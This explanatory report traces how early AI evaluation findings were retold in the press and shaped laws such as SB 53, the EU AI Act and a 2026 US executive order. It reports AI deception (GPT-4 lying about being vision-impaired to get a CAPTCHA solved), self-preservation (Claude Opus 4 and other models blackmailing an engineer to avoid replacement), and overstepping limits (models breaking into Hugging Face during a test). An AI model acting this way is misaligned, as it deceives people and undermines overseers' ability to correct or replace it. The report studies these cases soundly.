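Some of the first journalists were careful. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human* put the deception in its headline but also reported that ARC had tested a different version from the released one and had found that version ineffective overall. A PCMag report of 15 March, which a forum user reposted as *The robot apocalypse is nigh*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said whether researchers had helped the model. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) followed on 17 March with more information about the tests.

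Other accounts got the story wrong in opposite directions. Futurism's *No, I'm not a robot* reported that the model "was prompted" that it should not reveal it was a robot, which suggests that the researchers had ordered the lie. According to OpenAI, the researchers had only prompted the model to reason out loud. A column in The Spectator Australia on 24 May 2023 made the model sound more alarming by claiming that it had lied "to protect itself". At that point in the transcript, the model needed a CAPTCHA solved and nothing was threatening it.

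Researchers also differed in how they described the case. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) says that GPT-4 "did not behave fully autonomously" and received hints when it got stuck, but that nobody steered it into lying. This is a fair two-sentence summary of the transcript. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents the case as a "real example of deception". It mentions that someone prompted the model to contact the worker, but its short account ends, like OpenAI's, with the human providing the results. Both works cite OpenAI's report, so its influence on them is documented.

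The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story in a New York Times essay on 4 September 2024, more than a year after the survey had reported the hints. In an abridged version, *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human*, Harari (2024) writes that GPT-4 "went on the online hiring site TaskRabbit and contacted a human worker". He mentions that the experimenters asked the model to reason out loud, but leaves out the researcher at the browser, the hint, ARC's overall verdict and the expired puzzle. He concludes that the model had "the equivalent of a 'theory of mind'", meaning an ability to work out what another person thinks.

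A single exchange is weak evidence for that conclusion, even with all the conditions included. Harari's main proposal, a ban on bots that pretend to be human, depends much less on the missing details, because a person could also have operated the browser for a fraudulent bot, and the worker would still have believed a false answer.

The blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes a similar passage from a book by the journalist Gary Rivlin, who called the episode perhaps the "most frightening" of the behaviours OpenAI had found. The blogger wondered how a program that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA had managed to use an online payment system. The transcript shows that the researchers had supplied the account and the card, and that one of them was doing the clicking.

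ARC's reassuring verdict of "ineffective" applied to early versions of a 2023 model. METR's risk report of May 2026 concluded that agents inside the largest American developers could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation of their own. Quoting "ineffective" today as a description of AI in general would therefore mislead readers more than leaving the researcher at the browser out of the story.

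### GPT-4's place in the top 10 per cent

OpenAI also claimed at the same launch that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and places it at about the 90th percentile. The earlier model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

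OpenAI thanked Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, a centre at Stanford University, for running the exam. The first testers therefore included outsiders, although the public mostly heard the result from OpenAI. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams it reported. It scored each exam with and without the questions the model had seen in training, and reported the lower result.

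There was much less evidence for the percentile than for the score. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Within two months of the launch, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, completed a critique, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2023). He argued that OpenAI's percentile was probably too high.

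In the journal version, Martínez (2024) traces the figure to a likely source. In a footnote to a draft paper, the team that ran the exam wrote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. The best-known charts come from Illinois, which holds the exam in February and July. On its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

Most people who take the exam in February have failed it before. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. The median score on the charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 ranks much higher against the February group. On the July chart, its score is at about the 68th percentile.

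Even the July exam includes repeat candidates, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-timers. Their average score was about 287.6, 10 points below GPT-4's. He assumed that scores were normally distributed and worked out their spread from New York's pass rate. This put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile.

He then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with people who became lawyers. About 31 per cent of first-timers score below 270 and 62 per cent score below GPT-4, so another 31 per cent pass but score below GPT-4. Since 69 per cent pass, GPT-4 beats 31 of every 69 who pass, or 45 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 48 per cent, which is the figure in its table for a score of 300.

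| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

OpenAI's wording was therefore roughly true of one group of test takers, but few readers would have guessed that most of that group had failed before. OpenAI also described its percentiles as conservative because it reported the lower end when a score covered a range, but the choice of comparison group made a much larger difference than rounding down could correct.

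### Repeating the bar exam

Martínez also retested the multiple-choice half and closely replicated the original result. GPT-4 answered 75.6 per cent of the questions correctly in 50 runs, compared with 75.7 per cent in the original team's 18 runs.

The result still depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5 per cent when he gave it worked examples and his best instructions. Among July candidates, those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles. A critic who had tried only the plain prompt could have greatly overstated the error in OpenAI's score.

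Martínez found more to criticise in how the essays were graded. Official graders train for the task, follow a detailed scoring guide and practise on the same essays to make their marks consistent. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays reported no training in bar exam grading and compared the essays with good answers published by Maryland, whose scores nobody knew. At first, they also knew they were marking a machine's work. Martínez didn't produce a corrected essay score, so his percentiles still use the original one. If official graders would have been stricter, GPT-4's true rank was even lower than he estimated.

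The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, a news report on the first version of the critique. Each number is defensible for a particular comparison group, but a lawyer who wants to know whether GPT-4 can do legal work would learn more from the comparison with people who passed. Even that comparison reveals little about legal practice, because lawyers seldom answer multiple-choice questions in their work.

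### How the correction spread

In the journal version, Martínez listed several news outlets and two legal scholars who had repeated OpenAI's result. His critique got some coverage in 2023 and more when the journal published it on 30 March 2024, a year after the launch. Tech Brew (2024) reported it on 5 April and traced the original claim to OpenAI's technical report. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, covered a talk Martínez gave for the New York State Bar Association.

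These accounts made the correction more prominent than ARC's transcript ever was. Live Science put it in the headline of *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, along with the claim that the model "didn't even break the 70th percentile". That claim is right for the whole exam, though GPT-4 did much better on multiple choice. Someone who saw only the headline might also forget that GPT-4 had passed, scoring 28 points above the most common pass mark.

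In April 2025, *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, a paper about training a smaller model for the exam, presented the 90th-percentile claim together with its correction. It put GPT-4 in the 68th percentile among July candidates and the 45th among qualified lawyers, and noted how much worse GPT-4 had done on the written parts. The paper is a good example of a later account that keeps the conditions, except that it attributes the original claim to the team that ran the exam and doesn't mention OpenAI in that passage.

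These accounts from 2024 and 2025 show that Martínez's correction reached both the general press and researchers in the field. Because they all discuss his work, they can't show how many other writers were still repeating "top 10 per cent". By then GPT-4 was no longer the best model available, and a reader who wanted to know what AI could do for a lawyer needed a new test more than a more accurate percentile for the old one.

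### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

OpenAI previewed its o3 model on 20 December 2024, about four months before releasing it. One of the headline results came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The benchmark is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. The non-profit ARC Prize runs it and tested the preview model on a set of puzzles it keeps from the public.

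Earlier models had done badly on these hidden puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, GPT-4o scored 5 per cent and Claude 3.5 scored 14 per cent. In the same table, GPT-4o scored 43 per cent when Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used a harness that had it write many small programs for each puzzle and choose the most promising.

ARC Prize reported that the o3 preview scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. It disclosed the difference in computing power and the fact that OpenAI had trained the model on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Those puzzles exist for training, but using them made the comparison with models that had not been trained on them less direct.

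ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, quotes its results:

| Version of o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, six attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | Not applicable |
| Preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | Not applicable |
| Released model, low setting | 41% | No more than 3% |
| Released model, medium setting | 53% | No more than 3% |

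ARC Prize explained that the lower scores came from a different model, which OpenAI had adjusted for use in its products and which ran with less computing power. The lower scores therefore didn't mean the December test was wrong. The preview score was evidence of what OpenAI could achieve in December with a large budget, but customers who expected the same performance from the product in April would have been disappointed.

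The forum post's title adds a small error. ARC Prize had reported that neither setting exceeded 3 per cent, but the title presents this upper limit as a score. The title also gives the result on the harder benchmark, although the quoted text begins by saying that o3 did well on the older one. Someone who read only a December headline and this April title could think that o3 had fallen from 87.5 to 3 per cent, when most of that drop came from changing the test.

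OpenAI announced in December that o3 could solve just over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a maths benchmark it had paid Epoch AI to create. OpenAI's head of research said during the launch that this required "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a great deal of computing power for each answer. Epoch AI tested the released model in April and got about 10 per cent. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power. Epoch AI also used a newer and larger set of problems. The two tests therefore differed in at least the model, the computing power and the questions, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the gap.

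The broader claim about progress has held up better than the exact scores. An interviewee from ARC Prize recalled in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that ARC-AGI-1 had stayed hard for AI for five years until OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024 showed a "step-level change". That account omits the budget and the difference between preview and product, but it was right about the direction. Within about a year of the April results, ARC Prize had verified scores of around 98 per cent on the same benchmark, so those results did not show that the December progress was an illusion.

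### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail

The best-known finding about Claude Opus 4 came from its developer, Anthropic. The system card published with the model in May 2025 describes a test in which Claude works as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude reads emails implying that the company will soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

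Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs in which the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, and more often when the new system had different values. According to the card, Anthropic designed the scenario to leave Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to the decision-makers.

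The 84 per cent rate therefore comes from one scenario that Anthropic built to produce blackmail, and it can't be used to estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The BBC's headline the next day, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", included the planned removal but left out the restricted choice. The article itself mentioned the restriction and, like Vice's report on GPT-4, was more careful than its headline.

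A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 per cent of the time. This was good evidence that the problem reported in May was not peculiar to Claude. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

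Critics could draw an argument from the same study, in which Anthropic asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test. Claude blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This difference counts against the simple objection that Claude was just playing along with an obvious fiction. But Anthropic didn't choose at random which runs would look real to the model, so something else about those runs may explain part of the difference.

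*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, disputed how people interpret studies of AI scheming. It compared them with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and attributed human traits to animals too readily. This criticism concerns what the rate means, so a more precise rate wouldn't answer it. Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4 several times, so the 84 per cent figure now describes an old model in an artificial situation.

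### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The newest case began with two first numbers instead of one. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments whose rules a player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release the model:

- **62.7 per cent** with ARC Prize's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different developers.
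- **99.9 per cent** with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

Both results are genuine. The second may be more useful to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software, but a reader who wants to compare Astra with Claude needs the first. ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure. Even that was about twice the 30 per cent that Claude Opus 5 had scored in July.

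OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the higher score. The Next Web instead ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The headline slightly understates the model's role, since a harness can't solve the environments alone, but the article explained where the two figures came from. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

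It is too early to say which score later accounts will repeat. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so anyone who cites either score as the state of the art should check that it still is. ARC Prize published both scores and both set-ups on the same day, so readers won't have to reconstruct a missing condition from a footnote, as Martínez did.

### Comparing the five cases

The table separates the first tester from the first publisher, since they were often different.

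| Finding | Who tested first | Who told the public | What later evidence or explanation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA | An independent evaluator | The developer | The model had much more help than the first account implied |
| GPT-4's bar exam | The developer with outside partners | The developer | The score mostly held up; the percentile fell |
| o3 on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath | A benchmark organisation for one, the developer for the other | Both | The released model scored much lower |
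| Claude Opus 4 and blackmail | The developer | The developer | Other companies' models behaved similarly; critics disputed the meaning |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | A benchmark organisation | Both | Nothing yet; both set-ups were public from the start |

The CAPTCHA story has stayed close to its original form the longest. It has a plot, a victim and a memorable excuse, and its central claim, that the model made up a lie, is true. The conditions that retellings leave out take a paragraph to explain. The bar exam claim was easier to correct because Martínez could replace one percentile with another, and an editor could fit the new one into a headline. Lawyers also had a professional reason to care. Any of these differences might explain why the bar exam correction spread further, but two cases aren't enough to separate their effects.

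The kind of organization that tested first made no visible difference to whether later accounts kept a finding's conditions. ARC had no product to sell, but later accounts dropped the conditions on its finding as readily as those on OpenAI's exam result. This may be partly because OpenAI wrote the first public account of ARC's test. Anthropic, which did have a product to sell, published an alarming result about its own model and stated the main restriction plainly, but the BBC's headline left that restriction out.

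The amount of detail testers published mattered more visibly, though mainly to people who looked for it. ARC's transcript lets any reader check Harari's version. The team that ran the bar exam described its method well enough for Martínez to repeat the multiple-choice half, but OpenAI gave no source for its percentile, so he had to work out where it had probably come from. The CAPTCHA story kept circulating without its conditions even after they were public, so publishing them makes a correction possible but doesn't ensure that later writers will use it.

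## How early findings enter laws and government rules

An early finding lasts longer when officials build a rule around it, because a legislature has to pass an amendment to drop a disproved claim, while a journalist can drop it in the next article. It is often hard to show that a finding shaped a rule. The link is documented if the rule cites the finding or its drafters say they relied on it. Otherwise the link is inferred, usually from timing, but officials may have had the same idea earlier or for other reasons.

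### Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 order

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their own software and widely used open-source programs.

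Much of the technical evidence came from comparing Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave both models flaws already found in the Firefox browser and had them write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

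The larger claim, about thousands of serious flaws, was harder to check. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had not been fixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. Its contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. But Anthropic sent the most severe reports to reviewers first, so these may not be typical of the rest. Carlini and colleagues admitted that some claims were hard to verify, and published digital fingerprints of unreleased findings so that outsiders could later confirm what Anthropic had known in April.

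Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) the same month supported the claim of a large advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

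By early May, a shorter and less accurate version of Anthropic's account was circulating. Semafor reported in *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) that Mythos could find security flaws in "almost all websites". Anthropic had written about operating systems and browsers, and a flaw in a browser isn't a flaw in the websites it opens. Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of new models.

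The best evidence of a connection is an interview Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, gave on 6 May. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was studying an order under which developers would release risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". He also described an "all-of-government effort" to test Mythos. According to MeriTalk, Hassett expected the government to apply the order, or any alternative it chose, to Mythos first.

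The order President Trump signed on 2 June doesn't mention Mythos, Anthropic or any test result. Neither does *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet from the same day. A House Republican policy summary of the order does cite a World Economic Forum article about Mythos, to support its statement that new models can find and exploit flaws with little human help. The summary leaves out AISI's condition about weak defences, and the House Republicans who wrote it did not write the order.

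| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's findings reached US officials | Anthropic reported talks with them, and Hassett described the government's response | Documented |
| The findings led officials to consider an order | Hassett's interview | Documented by an official, but not in the order |
| The findings explain why the order covers only hacking | Timing, press reports and outside experts | Inferred |
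| AISI's results influenced the order | Timing | Inferred |
| The findings reached the House Republican summary | A citation to an article about Mythos | Documented, at second hand |

The government may have started some of its plans before Mythos was released. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites one source who said officials had been working on a security framework by then. That framework differed from the June order, since it would have put the Pentagon in charge of testing AI that federal, state and local governments use, but it shows that officials were already interested in such tests.

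The Mythos test results gave officials a reason to act, but they can't explain how strict the order is, because officials considered very different rules after the same finding. Politics seems to have determined which rules they chose. Hassett talked about proof of safety before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump postponed signing the later 90-day version on 21 May because he thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China. He then signed the 30-day version. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had argued that other countries' models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. Tech Policy Press reports that he preferred strengthening American systems to constraining American companies.

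### A rule about hacking only

The order's threshold measures how well a model can hack, not whether it will do so without being asked. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, their ability was less alarming than their use of it against a real company during a test. The order also doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* adds privacy, civil liberties, consumer protection and discrimination to the list of omissions.

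CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers partly fill the gap, because they cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But the order doesn't give CAISI a role by name. Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne told Axios that people would ask whether the administration was reducing the centre's role or redefining it. The White House replied that many agencies were contributing to its AI policy. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, collected experts' reactions to the order in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*. In it, deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues warn that two separate testing tracks could leave companies unsure which agency to deal with.

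There is still a good case for starting with hacking. The evidence was unusually concrete, since a software maker can check whether a reported flaw is real. Early warning is also especially useful for hacking, because a company can fix a flaw and distribute the fix within weeks, while nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in the 30 days the order allows. Nitansha Bansal of the Atlantic Council thinks the administration was right to focus on risks that are more immediate and directly relevant to national security. Developers may also accept a narrow rule more easily. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks says the framework applies only to a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability and that the shorter period lets companies take part without delaying releases.

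Sceptics doubt that even the hacking risk was so urgent. They argue, according to Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's announcement as proof of imminent disaster. But one uneventful launch is weak evidence of safety, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers may need months to learn how to use a new model.

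All this justifies dealing with hacking first, but it doesn't justify ignoring other risks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) suggests the government could later create similar arrangements for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. However, research on biological risks has given officials much less certain results.

### Three studies of biological assistance

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and OpenAI each published a study of whether language models would help someone plan a biological attack. In February 2026 another group published a much more realistic trial, in which beginners did practical work in a laboratory. All three compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model.

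| Study | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) | Twelve small teams planned a fictional attack over seven weeks | No statistically significant difference in how workable experts judged the plans |
| OpenAI, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of an attack | With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; neither difference was statistically significant |
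| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) | 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in building a virus | 5.2 per cent of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without |

The 2024 studies were small, and because they tested only planning and information, they couldn't show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory. RAND cautioned that it had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. OpenAI applied the standard correction for testing many measures, which reduces the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. It noted that the biologists' gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested accuracy alone. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore left open whether GPT-4 had helped.

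The 2026 trial addressed the criticism about laboratory work, but only four of the 77 participants with language models and five of the 76 without them completed the core tasks. Even if language models doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

The results for individual tasks are weak evidence that language models helped. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture (growing living cells in a dish), 69 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably didn't turn many beginners into capable virologists, but they may have helped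 somewhat or made no difference.

The participants worked from June to August 2025, and the results came out about six months later. No comparable laboratory trial has tested models from 2026. Newer models may help more because they know more and make fewer mistakes, or beginners may still fail because they lack manual skill. A trained biologist might also benefit in ways that a trial of beginners can't detect. Question-and-answer tests, such as the virology test on which Grok 4 outscored human experts, measure knowledge, so they can't show how much newer models would help either group in the laboratory.

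### From the biology studies to California law

The two early studies appeared just before California's debate over SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, including help with biological weapons. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, but he had published an outline of similar legislation in September 2023, so the studies can't have prompted the bill. Their inconclusive results gave more support to opponents such as Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who criticised the bill for concentrating on hypothetical risks.

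Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to rules not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He cited neither study in his veto message, so any influence they had on the veto is inferred.

Developers became more cautious in 2025. In May, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies called these steps precautionary. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that its model had crossed the capability threshold for those safeguards, but had not established that it had. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. A later writer who reports that the companies "found" their models could help build biological weapons is presenting uncertainty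 as a finding.

In the documented case, early findings reached law through an expert group that Newsom had asked for advice. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft report in March 2025, and their final version in June added new evidence about the risks of frontier models, including developers' own warnings about biological and chemical weapons. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, mentions the group's principles in its opening findings and includes expert-level help with such weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk. The law therefore rests partly and indirectly on developers' assessments. The 2026 trial came too late to affect it.

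The trial also appeared four months before the federal order, which leaves out biology. There is no evidence that officials left it out because the trial had reassured them, and the excitement about Mythos is a simpler explanation.

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Most AI laws avoid such disputes about capability by counting the computing operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

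Two round numbers have become standard thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that was to apply until the Commerce Department set a better definition. The order didn't explain the number. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so we can infer that the threshold was probably meant for the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³.

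The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the European Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, which it identified as GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the European threshold but below the American one.

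President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but two state laws use its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that number of operations, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold.

Even specialists can leave out part of such a definition when they summarize it. Bommasani and colleagues write that SB 1047 used a training cost threshold of $100 million. The final bill required both a cost above $100 million and more than 10²⁶ operations.

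The connection between training compute and capability has weakened since 2023 because developers have found ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If that rate had continued for three years, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would have needed about 4.6 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

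Developers can also improve a model's results without more training by letting it work longer on each answer. OpenAI's o3 preview scored 12 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 with 1,024 attempts per puzzle than with six. Another method, distillation, trains a small model on a large model's output, and it isn't obvious how much of the large model's training compute should count toward the small one's total. Bommasani and colleagues add that training compute doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for.

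### The case for a crude number

The alternatives have problems of their own. Lawmakers can choose among four kinds of threshold, which this table summarises from Bommasani and colleagues:

| What the rule counts | Example | When it is known | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's size | Number of employees | Before training | Small companies can make influential models, as DeepSeek did |
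| The cost of training | Computing operations | Developers can estimate it before training | It is a weak guide to risk |
| The model's test results | Skill at finding software flaws | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's effect | Number of business users | After release | Developers of downloadable models may not know who uses them |

Computing power is the only one of these that both concerns the model itself and is known in advance. This matters if a law requires precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft or keeping records of the data, because a developer that learns only after release that the law applied has missed the chance to comply. Companies that run data centres may also be able to check a developer's figure for computing power. A threshold based on the developer's own tests is easier to avoid. Bommasani and colleagues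 cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many never complied as a result.

They conclude that lawmakers shouldn't rely on training compute alone, but that it may work as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. If the filter flags a harmless model, the consequence is fairly small, since the model only undergoes some extra tests. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, so regulators need a second way to catch those below the compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its test results or having at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses.

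Trump's 2026 order uses test results instead. This suits the order's purpose because the government wants early access to models that are good at hacking, however much computing power went into them. But the developer has to train the model before anyone can apply the test.

### Why rules change more slowly than findings

An evaluator can publish a new result the day it is ready, but changing a law takes a draft, negotiations, votes and time for companies to adapt. Politicians who worked hard for a compromise may also be reluctant to reopen it, because their opponents could then weaken the rest of the law.

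Even the quick American response to Mythos was slower than the testing. In April, AISI reported that the model couldn't complete its simulated attack on industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported on 15 May that a newer checkpoint had succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI had therefore superseded its own finding before Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the agencies took another two months to complete the framework.

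The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that hacking capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months by AISI's February estimate, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, capabilities would have grown by about 75 per cent in the 116 days between Anthropic's announcement and the framework's deadline. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council asks whether 30 days with a model is enough for slower institutions when the government's own fast response took about 60.

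Delay also has benefits. Companies need stable rules to plan, and a slow process gives people time to correct first reports. A law drafted in the first week of May might have treated Mythos as a danger to almost every website. It is difficult to allow time for checking without also keeping rules after the evidence for them has changed.

### Powers to amend, review dates and duties to retest

A legislature can let an agency change a numerical threshold in a law without passing a new law. The EU's AI Act directs the Commission to amend the Act's computing threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. SB 1047 would have let a California agency set a new threshold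 from 2027.

This is probably the best method for a number that everyone expects to go out of date, and the right to object limits how far officials can stray from what the legislature intended. But officials may not use their power to amend the number. Raising the threshold frees some companies from duties, and lowering it imposes duties on others, so the agency will face lobbying either way.

A scheduled review requires officials to reexamine a rule even if nobody has complained. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, though the recommendations have no effect unless the legislature acts on them. The AI Act also schedules broader evaluations of the law every few years, which is a long interval for a numerical threshold that may lose much of its meaning within three years.

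| Rule | Current threshold | Who can change it | Required review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, with other grounds for designation | The Commission, subject to objection | Periodic evaluations of the Act |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The legislature | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of hacking ability | Federal agencies | None in the order |

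The American order is the easiest of the three to update. It requires agencies to "develop and maintain" their test of hacking ability, so they can change the test without asking Congress. But outsiders can't tell whether the agencies have changed it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role.

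The order's text also doesn't settle whether the threshold for Sacks's "step-change" should rise whenever ordinary models improve. If the agencies raise it, a model as capable as Mythos Preview will eventually fall below it, though it would be just as dangerous to a hospital that hadn't repaired its software. If they leave it where it is, most new models may soon exceed it, and the NSA will have to examine far more of them. The choice depends on whether the government mainly wants to learn about new abilities or to protect the defenders slowest to repair their software.

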